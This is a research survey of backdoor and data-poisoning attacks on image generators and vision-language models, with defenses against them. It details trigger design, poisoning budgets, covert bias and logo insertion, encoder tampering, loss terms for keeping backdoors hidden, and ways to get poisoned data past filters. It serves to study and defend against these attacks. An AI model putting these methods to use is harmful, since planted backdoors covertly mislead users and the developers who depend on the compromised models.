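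On Stable Diffusion 1.4, with both the encoder and the network tampered with, the output matched a chosen cartoon with an SSIM of about 0.94. A version that applied the style of Van Gogh succeeded 94% of the time. With a clean encoder and the tampered network, the SSIM with the cartoon was 0.11. For the tampered encoder with a clean network, Jiang and colleagues show sample pictures in which the backdoor does not activate, but give no success rate.

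This attack defeats the simplest use of the swap test. A tester who sees the cartoon disappear after installing a clean encoder will naturally blame the encoder and keep the denoising network, which has also been tampered with. To find both halves of the backdoor, the tester has to compare each component with a clean copy, and the encoder's half shows up only if the comparison includes the trigger.

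Splitting the backdoor doesn't hide it much once the two components are combined. T2IShield and UFID scored about as well against the cartoon version as against the target-prompt attack by Struppek and colleagues. All of the detectors did badly against the style version, but equally badly against the older attribute attack. Splitting mainly helps the attacker before the components are combined, because someone who tests either one separately finds nothing wrong. The drawback is that the same victim has to choose both of the attacker's files. Jiang and colleagues accept this because they care more about controlling who is affected than about reaching many victims.

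### Changing a concept through training data

An attacker who can only contribute pictures to someone else's training set has much less control. The best-known attack of this kind, Nightshade, has no trigger, but it gives an idea of how many pictures an outsider would need to plant a backdoor.

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Nightshade*, began with a simple attack that corrupts the word "dog" by pairing captions about dogs with pictures of cats. A model trained on enough of these pairs draws a cat when asked for a dog. Corrupting a concept this way took 500 to 1,000 pairs, including in Stable Diffusion XL. But mislabelled pictures are easy to spot, and it would be hard to get as many as 1,000 past a filter.

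Nightshade needs fewer poisoned samples because each one has a larger effect on the model. Ordinary pictures of cats vary in composition, lighting and captions, so their effects on the weights partly cancel out. Nightshade's samples are chosen and altered to change the weights in the same direction. They also look correctly labelled, because each starts as a real picture of a dog, and small changes to the pixels move the features a model extracts from it towards those of a cat. In one example, 50 Nightshade samples had a high probability of making Stable Diffusion XL draw a cow whenever a prompt mentioned a car.

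The damage spreads to related words. Poisoning "fantasy art" also affected "dragon" and the name of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, so rephrasing the prompt doesn't avoid it. After 250 attacks on different concepts, Stable Diffusion XL could no longer produce meaningful pictures. Shan and colleagues propose the method as a way for artists to deter companies from taking their work without permission.

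### What a poisoning rate means

Papers usually report a poisoning budget as a percentage, but the same percentage can mean vastly different numbers of pictures in datasets of different sizes. The table compares a small fine-tuning set, a hypothetical update of an existing model, and LAION-Aesthetic, a public collection of about 600 million captioned pictures.

| Poisoning rate | Set of 50 | Update with 100,000 | LAION-Aesthetic |
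|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15 | 30,000 | 180 million |
| 20% | 10 | 20,000 | 120 million |
| 1% | Less than one | 1,000 | 6 million |
| 0.1% | Less than one | 100 | 600,000 |

An adapter's author controls the entire training set and can easily poison 30% of it. An outsider has almost no chance of poisoning that share of a web-scale collection. Shan and colleagues note that backdoors in classifiers typically require poisoning more than 5% of the data, and that one earlier backdoor in a diffusion model required half. They argue that poisoned pictures should be measured against clean pictures of the same concept and closely related ones, not against the whole set, because pictures of boats and cakes do little to preserve the meaning a model learns for "dog". The attacker only needs enough poisoned pictures to outweigh the clean ones in that smaller group.

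In LAION-Aesthetic, the word "dog" appears in the captions of about 0.1% of the pictures, or 600,000. More than 92% of concepts appear with fewer than 240,000 pictures each. Pictures captioned with related words add to a concept's clean training data, in some cases greatly. "Portrait" appears with 0.17% of pictures, but the share rises to 3.28% when words of similar meaning are included. The share for "anime" rises only from 0.027% to 0.036%, which makes it much easier to poison.

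These counts are far below 600 million but still much larger than 50. Shan and colleagues say that a typical concept has training samples "on the order of thousands". That may be true of rare words, but even "alien", the rarest of the ten popular prompt words they list, has about 52,000 pictures. Fifty poisoned samples could hardly outweigh that many if every picture counted equally and the model learned them all at once.

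Poisoning is more plausible when developers update an existing model than when they train one from scratch. Training from scratch is expensive (the first Stable Diffusion cost around $600,000), so developers usually continue from an earlier version. If 0.1% of the pictures in a 100,000-picture update showed dogs, there would be only 100 dog pictures. One thousand pictures of cats labelled as dogs would outnumber them ten to one, and 100 of Nightshade's stronger samples would equal them in number.

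Planting a backdoor in a full model by plain poisoning would probably take more than Nightshade's 50 samples. Nightshade can let "car" lose its meaning, but a backdoor has to change "cool car" while keeping "car" intact. Clean pictures of cars therefore work against the attacker even if none of their captions contains the word "cool". The plainly poisoned adapter of Lyu and colleagues failed because of this conflict, despite its 30% share. Plain poisoning might work better on a full model, which has more room to learn an exception than a small adapter does.

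### Number or share?

A larger training set is safer if an attack's success depends on the share of samples that are poisoned. If it depends on the number instead, an attacker needs no more poisoned samples for a large set than for a small one. Experiments on image generators don't settle which is true, because they rarely change the number without also changing the share.

Huang and colleagues always used six pictures and varied how many showed the wrong object. With Textual Inversion, one or two wrong pictures had almost no effect, three gave success rates of 49% and 75% for their two triggers, and five gave 98% or more. The attack starts to work when around half the pictures are wrong, but because the total was always six, the threshold could be either three pictures or 50%.

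Chen and colleagues come closer to separating the effect of the number of poisoned pictures from that of their share. In PoisonLoRA, each clean picture has a poisoned twin, so the share presumably stayed the same when they changed the size of the set. Success with the phishing link rose from under 30% with five samples to nearly 100% with 15. The number therefore matters even at a constant share, at least when it is very small. Nobody has shown that the share matters at a constant number for these adapters, by adding clean pictures to a fixed set of poisoned ones.

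The number of poisoned images an attack needs also depends on the method. Chen and colleagues tested several older attacks on a training set of 50 images, 20% of them poisoned, and none succeeded more than 7.4% of the time. Nightshade succeeded between 0% and 6% of the time, but it was designed for far more than ten poisoned images, so its low success rate reflects the small number of images more than any weakness in the attack.

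For language models, poisoning an adapter seems to be easier. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) planted a backdoor in an adapter for a small Qwen model that classifies prompts, and a small fraction of poisoned examples was enough to make the backdoor fully reliable. The trigger was a reference to an RFC (a numbered internet standard), and the backdoor responded to any RFC reference, including ones it had not seen. The result can't be carried over to image generators, because a classifier has to change a label, while an image generator has to draw a different object for a nearly identical phrase.

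### Getting pictures into a web-scale dataset

Posting poisoned pictures online takes no special access. Shan and colleagues describe training sets of 500 million to 5 billion pictures that developers collected from the web with very little moderation. The captions often come from a picture's ALT text, the description in a web page's code that browsers normally display only if the picture fails to load, so an attacker can write a false caption that visitors to the page usually won't see.

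The main check is software that removes image-caption pairs whose captions are missing or don't seem to match the picture. This should catch many pictures of cats labelled as dogs, which is one reason Nightshade disguises its samples. SilentBadDiffusion, an attack on people who fine-tune models with public datasets, instead spreads pieces of a copyrighted picture over many samples, so that no single sample is a copy that a filter could match. The trained model then recreates the copyrighted content when prompted.

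Chen and colleagues dismiss attacks on huge public datasets as impractical, while Shan and colleagues think an ordinary internet user could carry one out. Part of the disagreement is about reliability. An adapter's author can test the backdoor before publishing the adapter, but someone who posts poisoned pictures doesn't know whether a developer will collect them, when, or for which model. If an attack needs 100 pictures in the training set and the developer collects one in 50 of those posted, the attacker has to post 5,000. A determined person with a script could still do this, but there would be many more pictures for somebody to notice.

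## Hidden bias, advertising and political symbols in generated images

An attacker can get past filters that compare pictures with captions by changing only what the caption doesn't mention. Similarly, in covert manipulation, the finished model's picture still satisfies the user's prompt, but the attacker controls a detail that the prompt left open.

The prompt "a doctor reading a book" doesn't specify the doctor's age, sex, skin colour or clothes, or the colour of the wall. A backdoor that changes only such details is harder to spot than the Rick Astley backdoor, which ignores the prompt. If a model nearly always gives doctors the same skin colour, no single image reveals the bias. The branded burgers of Vice and colleagues are an early example of such a backdoor, since a burger in a McDonald's wrapper still matches a prompt for a burger.

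An attack that replaces the requested picture produces one that doesn't match the prompt. A covertly manipulated model still produces pictures that match, but it produces some of them far more often than a clean model does. Checking whether a picture matches its prompt therefore can't distinguish the manipulated model from a clean one. A tester has to compare many pictures and know which detail to count.

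### Two ordinary words as a trigger

In *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models*, Naseh, Roh and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors of this type with pairs of common words as triggers. When a prompt contains both "president" and "writing", the model draws a president writing, as requested, but makes the president bald and adds a red tie. Either word alone is supposed to have no effect.

To make the poisoned samples, the researchers had GPT-4 write prompts containing both trigger words and the bias, then generated images from them with Midjourney, a commercial image generator. They then deleted the bias from the captions. For example, the caption for an image of a bald president in a red tie mentions only a president who is writing, so it is true but incomplete. A model trained on many such pairs learns to draw writing presidents as bald men in red ties. Clean samples with only one of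 the two trigger words teach it to treat each word normally when the other is absent.

Real pictures would have been too scarce. In LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million captioned pictures, 1,005 captions contain both "president" and "writing", but only one of those pictures shows a bald president in a red tie. About 78% of the artificial image-caption pairs passed the similarity test that LAION's creators used to remove mismatched captions. These pairs have no false labels, so they don't need to be disguised as Nightshade's samples do.

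The table shows the share of pictures with the planted detail when both trigger words are in the prompt. Each value is based on 6,000 pictures generated from 300 varied prompts. The first three rows are for Stable Diffusion XL and the others are for Stable Diffusion 2.

| Trigger words | Planted detail | Clean model | Tampered model | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "president", "writing" | Bald, with a red tie | 12.0% | 64.6% | 5.4 times |
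| "Chinese", "eating" | Old person | 43.9% | 68.8% | 1.6 times |
| "professor", "cinematic" | Woman | 8.6% | 68.5% | 8.0 times |
| "president", "writing" | Yellow wall | 13.5% | 50.2% | 3.7 times |
| "doctor", "reading" | Dark-skinned person | 18.2% | 80.8% | 4.4 times |
| "Einstein", "writing" | Top hat | 6.9% | 47.4% | 6.9 times |

The abstract reports increases of four to eight times, which fits every row except age. The clean model already generated an old person 44% of the time, so that rate could rise to at most 2.3 times its original value.

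Comparing pictures with prompts doesn't reveal the tampering. In all six cases, the clean and tampered models' CLIP scores differ by at most 0.1, while typical scores are around 20. A single picture of a bald president in a red tie is also weak evidence, because the clean model sometimes draws one too, but four in a row would be much stronger. If the pictures are independent, the clean model would draw four in a row about once in 5,000 tries, and the tampered model would do so 17% of the time.

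Naseh and colleagues' results suggest that a defender with a clean copy of the model could find the bias by testing one word at a time, because it also appears when a prompt contains only one of the trigger words. For "professor" without "cinematic", the share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7%. For "doctor" without "reading", the share of dark-skinned people rose from 16.6% to 33.9%. Testing single words would be easier than searching through combinations of words, which Naseh and colleagues argue a defender would have to do to find the trigger.

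The stated cost of $12 to $18 covers only the production of 400 poisoned samples: $10 to $15 for the pictures and $2.80 for the prompts. It excludes retraining the model or getting the samples into someone else's training set, which is the hard part for an outsider. The published version of the study, *Backdooring Bias (B^2) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025), gives a cost of $10 to $15.

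In one experiment, they kept the number of poisoned samples at 400 and enlarged the training set from 10,000 to 200,000, so the poisoned share fell from 4% to 0.2%. Even at 0.2%, the model showed the bias significantly more often than a clean model. A low share of poisoned samples is therefore poor protection when few clean pictures match the trigger.

The same scarcity may explain why the bias persists after further training. Naseh and colleagues retrained the tampered models for the doctor and Einstein cases on 5,000 to 50,000 clean pictures. The bias weakened as the number of clean pictures grew, but stayed above the clean model's level. In LAION-400M, only about one caption in 500,000 contains both "doctor" and "reading". A random sample of 50,000 pictures would probably include no such caption, so nothing in it would directly correct the association.

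### Logos without a trigger

A model can also learn to reproduce a detail that its training captions never mention, if the detail appears in pictures with all kinds of captions. In *Silent Branding Attack*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion XL on pictures that all contained the same toy, with captions that never mentioned it. The toy then appeared in all their sample pictures, even for a prompt about a cosy campfire. Their attack uses a company's logo in the same way, so that the model adds the logo to pictures without being asked.

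Jang and colleagues insert logos into training pictures with an image generator trained on the logo. They don't paste the logo at random because it would look like a sticker, and the trained model would reproduce it that way. The generator first redraws each picture slightly, and the logo appears where it fits the scene. On one tarot card, the Nvidia logo became part of a crown. A detector finds the logo in the redrawn picture, and the generator then adds it to the original in the same place, matching the colours and style. The rest of the picture and the caption stay the same.

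Jang and colleagues tested eight invented logos and six real ones that the original model couldn't draw. The main results are averages over the invented logos, for prompts that don't mention a logo. They also tried adding a trigger, either by putting "4K, high quality" in the poisoned captions or by placing logos only on backpacks. The table shows how often the logo appeared after training on pictures from Midjourney.

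| Share of training pictures with the logo | No trigger | "4K, high quality" | "backpack" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Not reported | 6.5% | 8.5% |
| 5% | Not reported | 45.5% | 48.5% |
| 10% | Not reported | 51.5% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 10.5% | 65.0% | 78.5% |
| 50% | 25.6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 100% | 45.0% | Not reported | Not reported |

These figures may be slightly high, because people who checked the pictures in which the automatic detector had found the logo agreed with it 85% of the time. If the detector missed no logos, the true rate would be about 38% rather than 45%.

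The attack also worked on FLUX, a newer generator, where the logo appeared in 24% of pictures. Jang and colleagues then trained a second model on the first one's output, and it produced the logo too. They found the effect comparable to training on a set with the same share of poisoned pictures. By the figures in the table, if the first model shows the logo half the time, the second would show it about a quarter of the time, so the logo would become rarer over several generations of models unless somebody kept adding it.

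### Backdoor or poisoning

Jang and colleagues say that a backdoor attack requires access to the model's weights or the software that runs it, while poisoning requires access only to the data. By that distinction, the attack by Naseh and colleagues would not be a backdoor, although it has a trigger and a target. If a backdoor is instead defined by having a trigger, only the main version of Silent Branding is plain poisoning, and the version with the trigger "backpack" is a backdoor that the attacker plants by poisoning.

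An attacker who uses a trigger needs to poison much less data. With a trigger, adding the logo to 5% of the training pictures gave about the same rate as adding it to all of them without a trigger, which gave 45%. When there is a trigger, the poisoned pictures compete only with clean ones whose captions match it. An outsider who can add only a few pictures to a large collection therefore has good reason to use one.

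Whether an attack uses a trigger also affects what a defender should look for. The main version of Silent Branding has no trigger, so neither a search for triggers nor a detector that separates triggered prompts from clean ones will find it. However, a few dozen ordinary prompts could reveal the logo, whereas the owner of a model with the backpack backdoor could use the model for months without asking for a backpack, and so miss the backdoor.

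A defender can detect either version from the training data, but only by examining several pictures together. GPT-4o usually accepted poisoned pictures when it saw them one at a time. When it saw several at once and was asked what they had in common, it often, but not always, noticed the repeated logo. Jang and colleagues consider this group check too expensive for large datasets.

### What viewers notice

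A high success rate shows that the planted content appears. Calling the attack "covert" also implies that people overlook that content, which the success rate doesn't measure. Naseh and colleagues treat a bias as hard to detect when the pictures match their prompts and not all of them show the bias. This is a reasonable guess about users, but they didn't test it. They had people judge 500 of the pictures, but only to check the vision-language model that counted the biased ones.

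Jang and colleagues showed each participant 25 pictures with a blended logo and 25 originals, one at a time, and asked which were suitable for training a model. Participants knew that some pictures might have been manipulated, but they rarely rejected the blended ones for that reason. They easily spotted logos pasted at random. This is good evidence that a person checking a dataset would miss the blended logos. For pictures from the poisoned model, the instructions told participants to look for a hidden logo and showed them what it looked like, so the test doesn't measure whether an ordinary user would notice the logo.

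Another attack plants a mood, which can take a different form in every picture. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, had GPT-4 write 200 neutral prompts and a gloomier version of each. The average difference between their embeddings gives a direction, d. A small added module then changes the embedding v of every user's prompt to

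v + a(v) ⊙ d

where a(v) adjusts the strength of each part of d to suit the prompt. The result may be a sadder face, a slumped posture or a darker background. The module sits between the text encoder and the denoising network, so comparing those two components with clean copies would reveal nothing. The attack has no trigger unless the provider applies it only to some users, such as those with certain IP addresses.

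Huang and colleagues showed 24 people pairs of pictures, one from the normal model and one with the negative mood. When asked which picture was more likely to contain a planted bias, participants chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the normal one 35.7%, and were unsure the rest of the time. When asked which was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the normal one 8.9%. People could therefore recognize the mood when asked about it, but it didn't make them more likely to suspect a planted bias.

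None of these experiments used a real political symbol. Naseh and colleagues count the bald president, and even the yellow wall, as political bias. Jang and colleagues warn that their method could insert hate symbols. A generator could probably learn a party emblem as easily as a logo, but people might notice a familiar and offensive symbol much sooner than an unfamiliar company's logo.

### Whether viewers change their views

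Jang and colleagues appeal to the mere-exposure effect, the finding that people tend to prefer things they have seen repeatedly. Huang and colleagues suggest that long exposure to gloomy pictures could influence people without their knowledge. Neither group measured whether anyone's preferences or opinions changed. Naseh and colleagues leave the effect on users' beliefs to future work.

Research on biases that nobody planted provides more direct evidence. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, ran four preregistered experiments with participants in the United States. In one, participants estimated what percentage of American accountants, for example, are men. Before estimating, one group saw six generated pictures of male accountants, another saw three men and three women, and a comparison group saw no pictures.

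The group that saw only men gave higher estimates than the comparison group, and the group that saw the balanced set gave lower ones. Similar experiments on how many Middle Eastern men have beards and how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads showed the same pattern. In the fourth experiment, pictures of only white people did not significantly raise estimates of how many people in a profession are white, but a varied set lowered them. Whether participants believed the pictures came from an AI or an artist made no significant difference.

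This suggests that a planted skew could also shift people's estimates, since the effect seems to depend on what the pictures show and not on where they come from. But the experiment's design made an effect easier to find. Participants had to state the age and perceived gender of each person before giving their estimate, which drew their attention to the feature being studied. They answered immediately afterwards, so the change may not have lasted. The biased sets were also completely one-sided, whereas Naseh and colleagues recommend a weaker bias that is harder to notice. Finally, changing someone's estimate of how many accountants are men may not change how they vote or what they buy.

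### Planted or learned?

A planted bias is much harder to detect when the clean model already has the same bias. Naseh and colleagues planted a skew towards dark-skinned doctors, which was easy to measure because the clean model rarely drew them. By contrast, AlDahoul and colleagues found that an untampered Stable Diffusion XL already drew men in about 90% of its pictures of doctors, and that most of its doctors were white. An attacker could therefore raise the share of men by about ten percentage points at most. *The Digital Mirror* and similar studies of occupational stereotypes can establish that a generator favours white men when drawing doctors, but measuring the output doesn't explain how the skew got there.

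A mismatch between a model's output and its training data is weak evidence of tampering, because a skew learned without tampering often doesn't match the data either. In a sample of 88,714 faces from the data behind Stable Diffusion, AlDahoul and colleagues found equal numbers of men and women, yet 65% of the images the model generated for "a photo of a person" showed men. White faces, by contrast, were less common in the generated images than in the data (47% compared with 63%).

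If the skew has a two-word trigger, the auditor can test whether the words have an unusual effect together. Let r be the share of pictures with the suspicious detail. The extra effect of the pair is

r(both words) − r(first only) − r(second only) + r(neither)

In Naseh and colleagues' case of dark-skinned doctors, this comes to 80.8 − 33.9 − 31.1 + 7.7, or 23.5 percentage points, in the tampered model and −0.9 in the clean one. The tampered model's figure is between 10 and 45 points in five of their six cases, while no clean model exceeds about 3. The test fails for female professors, at −22 points, because "professor" alone already produced most of the bias. It would also fail for doctors who are white men, because a rate that starts at 90% can rise very little. A positive result would not prove intent, since ordinary photographs can also link two words.

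An auditor can learn more with a clean earlier version of the model. If both versions get the same prompts and starting noise, any difference in the images must come from later changes to the model. Those changes could be innocent, such as further training on stock photographs of hospitals, so the auditor would also have to examine the added data. Several hundred pictures of white male doctors reading, all in a similar style and from one source, would be suspicious if the doctors in the rest of the data were more varied.

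An auditor who has neither an earlier version of the model nor its training data may be unable to tell whether a skew was planted or learned, because a planted skew without a trigger can produce exactly the same pictures as a learned one. The auditor can still correct the output. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion XL that chooses at random among 12 adapters, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and it drew men and women about equally often across professions. This method would probably also counteract a planted skew in race or gender, but it would not remove a planted logo from a doctor's coat.

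## Vision-language models that write the attacker's text

Users of an image generator see the picture it makes, but people often use a vision-language model because they can't look at the images themselves or have too many to look at, so a false answer may go unnoticed. An attacker can plant a backdoor in the image encoder, the connector or the language model. Many vision-language models share the same few encoders, including CLIP's, and the earliest work on these backdoors dealt only with CLIP.

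### Poisoned captions in CLIP

CLIP learns from captioned images from the web, and it can classify a photograph by finding the text whose embedding is closest to the photograph's. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) showed that an attacker needs to control only a small part of the training data. To target "basketball", for example, the attacker puts a small checkerboard patch on many different photographs and captions each one with text about basketball. The photographs have only the patch in common, so the model learns to place any image with the patch near texts about basketball.

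The captions also need to vary. If all the poisoned pictures had the same caption, training could bring each pair together by moving that caption's embedding towards the pictures, and the image encoder might learn nothing about the patch. With many captions, changing how the encoder responds to the patch is easier than moving every caption's embedding.

The experiments used Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million pairs. Poisoning 300 pairs, or 0.01% of the set, gave an attack success rate of 50%. Comparable attacks on ordinary classifiers had needed to poison about 1% of their training data. Two unrelated photographs typically had a cosine similarity of 0.1, but adding the patch to both raised it to 0.78. Accuracy on clean pictures did not fall significantly.

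Carlini and Terzis also tried poisoning without a trigger, to make the model misclassify one chosen photograph. Three poisoned pairs in a dataset of 3 million succeeded 40% of the time, and 15 in a different dataset of 15 million succeeded 20% of the time. If only the number of poisoned pairs mattered, 15 should have worked better than three, so their share of the dataset may matter too. But each rate comes from about 32 trained models, so the difference could be chance.

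The backdoor worked less reliably on a new classifier trained on CLIP's embeddings than when the embeddings were compared with texts. In some cases the patch worked with the texts but not with the new classifier. An attack on CLIP therefore doesn't always carry over to systems built on it.

Defenders can try to remove these backdoors by training a suspect model further on clean pairs, as *CleanCLIP* does. *BadCLIP++* (2026) is designed to survive this. Its trigger is a tiny pattern that resembles a QR code, and its training gathers the embeddings of triggered pictures into a small cluster. A theoretical analysis concludes that clean fine-tuning then pushes the weights in much the same direction as the backdoor training did, so it doesn't undo the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* reports near-perfect success in tests with five model architectures and nineteen defences. It poisoned 0.3% of the data, 30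 times the share with which Carlini and Terzis reached 50% success.

### From the encoder to the answer

A vision-language model needs more detail from the encoder than a classifier does. CLIP compares images with captions using a single short vector, for example one of 512 numbers. The language model receives the encoder's internal vectors, which can contain more than 40,000 numbers in total and also describe colours, positions and the background. An attacker who wants the model to describe a particular false scene has to control most of these numbers.

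Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders for Large Vision Language Models*, tested whether poisoned captions give that much control. They planted backdoors in two CLIP encoders and measured how closely the embeddings of triggered pictures matched that of one chosen target picture. On the first encoder, the similarity was 0.232 before any tampering, 0.265 after the attack by Carlini and Terzis, and 0.244 after BadCLIP, the predecessor of *BadCLIP++*. On the second, neither attack raised it by more than 0.007. Poisoned captions can teach an encoder that a patch means "basketball", but they don't make it represent a particular basketball game. (Neither attack was designed to do this, so the low scores don't mean that they fail at their own task.)

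BadVision, the attack that Liu and Zhang propose, skips the captions and retrains a finished encoder directly. It is the image counterpart of the Rick Astley attack on the text encoder. Write f for the clean encoder, f* for the tampered one and Δ for the trigger. The attacker wants

f*(x + Δ) ≈ f(target picture)

for every picture x, and f*(x) ≈ f(x) without the trigger. The attacker needs the clean encoder and a collection of images, but doesn't have to know which language model a developer will attach.

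Liu and Zhang's trigger is a pattern of noise too faint for people to see. Before changing the encoder, the attacker searches for a pattern that already moves its representations of pictures towards the target, so retraining changes the weights less. Liu and Zhang also train the encoder to ignore other faint patterns. One kind of detector searches for a small change that makes all pictures look alike to the encoder, which is much easier to find in most backdoored encoders than in clean ones. This search doesn't expose an encoder that responds only to the exact trigger.

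Suppose a developer connects the tampered encoder to a clean language model, and a user submits a photograph of a boat with the trigger added. If the target picture shows a burning house, the language model receives vectors that represent one. The language model still works normally, so it can describe the fire and answer follow-up questions about it without contradicting itself.

Liu and Zhang report a success rate of over 99% on two types of encoder and the vision-language models built on them. Across eight benchmarks, the trigger caused a 77.6% relative error in visual understanding, which presumably means the models lost about three quarters of their usual scores. They also point out that a backdoor planted by fine-tuning the whole model doesn't transfer even between two sizes of LLaVA, whereas any model built on a tampered encoder inherits its backdoor.

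LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 keep their encoders frozen throughout training, so the encoder in a finished copy should be identical to the one the encoder's publisher released. An owner can check for tampering by comparing the two files, without knowing anything about the trigger. This doesn't help if the supplier openly offers a modified encoder, since every weight may then differ for legitimate reasons.

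### A phrase inside an accurate caption

*TrojVLM* (Lyu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) aims to insert a phrase into an otherwise true description, whereas BadVision makes the whole description false. The researchers retrained only the connector of BLIP-2, an open model from 2023. The connector condenses each image into 32 vectors for the language model. The trigger was a square of pixels covering less than 0.8% of the image. The inserted phrase was the word "banana", a made-up web address, or the sentence "i have successfully attacked this model, lol".

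Each poisoned sample is an ordinary captioned picture with the square added and the phrase inserted at a random place in the caption. For example, "a dog runs on a beach" might become "a dog banana runs on a beach". Training on such sentences can damage the model's language ability, because in normal text "banana" doesn't follow "dog". Sample outputs from a model trained in the usual way included the odd phrase "eating a spoon" and repetitions of the target.

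The usual way is the language modelling loss. For a caption of N tokens, it is

L(language) = −(1/N) Σ log P(oᵢ)

where P(oᵢ) is the probability that the model gives to the correct token oᵢ, based on the image, the prompt and the tokens before it. Lyu, Pang and colleagues add a semantic preservation loss:

L(semantic) = −(1/N) Σ cos(êᵢ, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the correct token and êᵢ is the model's predicted embedding. Suppose the correct word is "plate" and two models both give it a probability of 0.5, so their language loss for that word is the same, 0.69. If one model's predicted embedding is close to "dish" and the other's is closer to "spoon", their cosine similarities to "plate" might be 0.9 and 0.4. The second loss is then lower for the first model, because its prediction is closer in meaning to the correct word. Both losses cover clean and poisoned samples, and in a poisoned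 sample the "correct" text includes the attacker's phrase.

The phrase appeared in responses to 97.5% to 99.7% of triggered images across three captioning datasets and two sets of questions. Success rates were also at least 95.6% on two other open models, MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP.

Lyu, Pang and colleagues deleted the phrase from each caption and compared the rest with human-written captions. On Flickr8k, a set of everyday photographs, captions for triggered images had a CIDEr score of 114.3 when the target was the sentence, compared with 113.5 for the untouched model on clean images. The description therefore stays about as accurate as before, but a reader would still notice the announcement of an attack in the caption. The web address is a more realistic target, since people might click on it.

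The second loss helps less than the examples suggest, because ordinary training already preserved most of the caption. Removing this loss lowered CIDEr on Flickr8k by 2.3 to 5.9 points and the success rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

The phrase also seems to depend on the trigger alone. The researchers kept only the 1% of image tokens that contained the square and set the rest to zero. This removed the scene from the model's input, but the model still produced the phrase at a high rate.

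### Without the original training data

TrojVLM assumes that the attacker has the victim's training data, which someone who downloads a finished model usually lacks. *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes VLOOD, an attack that uses 3,000 image-text pairs from a different public dataset, plus a triggered copy of each. The target phrase is "bad model with backdoor injection".

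When trained the ordinary way on so little data, the model inserted the phrase for 99.9% of triggered images but also for 62.7% of clean ones, so anyone using it would discover the backdoor. VLOOD adds three components to prevent this.

The first, clean knowledge preservation, penalises the difference between the next-token probabilities of the original and tampered models on clean inputs, measured as KL(original ‖ tampered). The original model's output replaces the missing data as the target for the tampered model. The second, conceptual consistency preservation, adds up the differences between the predicted and correct token embeddings on triggered inputs, element by element, to keep the description close to the picture.

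The third component is a weight, λ, that changes during training:

L = (1 − λ)(clean losses) + λ(triggered losses)

λ rises when the model does better on clean samples than on triggered ones, which gives the triggered samples more weight, and falls when the model does better on triggered samples.

Lyu, Yao and colleagues tested the components on Flickr8k, adding them to ordinary training one at a time and then all together:

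| Training | Phrase on clean images | Phrase on triggered images | CIDEr, clean | CIDEr, triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss only | 62.7% | 99.9% | 111.9 | 111.4 |
| With clean knowledge preservation | 0% | 0% | 114.0 | 111.6 |
| With conceptual consistency preservation | 85.2% | 99.9% | 107.6 | 109.5 |
| With changing weights | 0% | 99.9% | 104.0 | 109.7 |
| With all three | 0% | 99.9% | 115.0 | 110.7 |

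Clean knowledge preservation by itself removes the backdoor completely. This is also relevant to defenders, although they would need a clean copy of the model. The changing weights confine the phrase to triggered images but lower caption quality somewhat, and combining the components restores it. The results offer little evidence that conceptual consistency preservation improves the description, since captions for triggered images scored slightly lower with it than with ordinary training.

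The next table compares VLOOD with TrojVLM on BLIP-2. TrojVLM's target here is the sentence about a successful attack. The first three rows give CIDEr scores for captions, and the last two give accuracy on questions. Both studies removed the target phrase before scoring the output for triggered images.

| Dataset | Untouched model | TrojVLM, clean / triggered | TrojVLM success | VLOOD, clean / triggered | VLOOD success |
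|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 113.5 | 114.7 / 114.3 | 97.9% | 115.0 / 110.7 | 99.9% |
| Flickr30k | 95.1 | 96.6 / 99.4 | 99.6% | 93.0 / 90.7 | 99.7% |
| COCO | 134.7 | 135.8 / 136.8 | 99.7% | 135.1 / 122.1 | 99.8% |
| OK-VQA | 45.0 | 43.4 / 45.7 | 98.1% | 39.4 / 43.1 | 97.7% |
| VQAv2 | 66.1 | 65.5 / 66.2 | 99.6% | 60.9 / 56.6 | 98.3% |

An attacker who lacks the original data can make the phrase appear almost as reliably, but the model becomes worse at answering questions. On clean images, the model backdoored with VLOOD scores more than five points below the untouched model on both sets of questions. A buyer who ran a standard benchmark and knew what score to expect could notice the drop.

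The datasets are also more alike than the term "out-of-distribution" suggests. All three captioning datasets contain everyday photographs with short human-written descriptions, so training on one and testing on another is a fairly small change. Using holiday pictures to attack a model built for medical scans would be a harder test.

### From a fixed phrase to a hidden question

A phrase that never changes is easy to look for, even without knowing what it is. Tran and Nguyen (2026), in *Phantasia*, adapted a method called ONION, which finds words that don't belong in a sentence. It uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how unlikely a language model finds a text. The score of word i in a sentence s is

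Fᵢ = PPL(s) − PPL(s without word i)

Deleting "banana" from "a dog banana runs on a beach" makes the sentence much more natural, so "banana" gets a high score. ONION-R, a variant of this method, keeps deleting high-scoring words until the scores look normal, so it can remove whole phrases. It cut TrojVLM's success rate from 98.2% to 1.8% and VLOOD's from 93.2% to 2.9%.

A false description doesn't have this weakness, because a sentence like "A dog paddling in the water" is natural even when the photograph shows a girl. But some of these attacks still produce much the same text every time. BadVision, for example, makes the model describe the same target picture for every triggered picture.

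Tran and Nguyen's second filter, STRIP-P, looks for answers that depend too little on the image. It blends a suspicious image with several others and measures how much the perplexity of the answer varies. The answer changes with the blend if the image is clean, but stays much the same if a trigger controls it. STRIP-P separated nearly all triggered images from clean ones for AnyDoor and Shadowcast. It might work on BadVision for the same reason, though blending could weaken BadVision's faint trigger.

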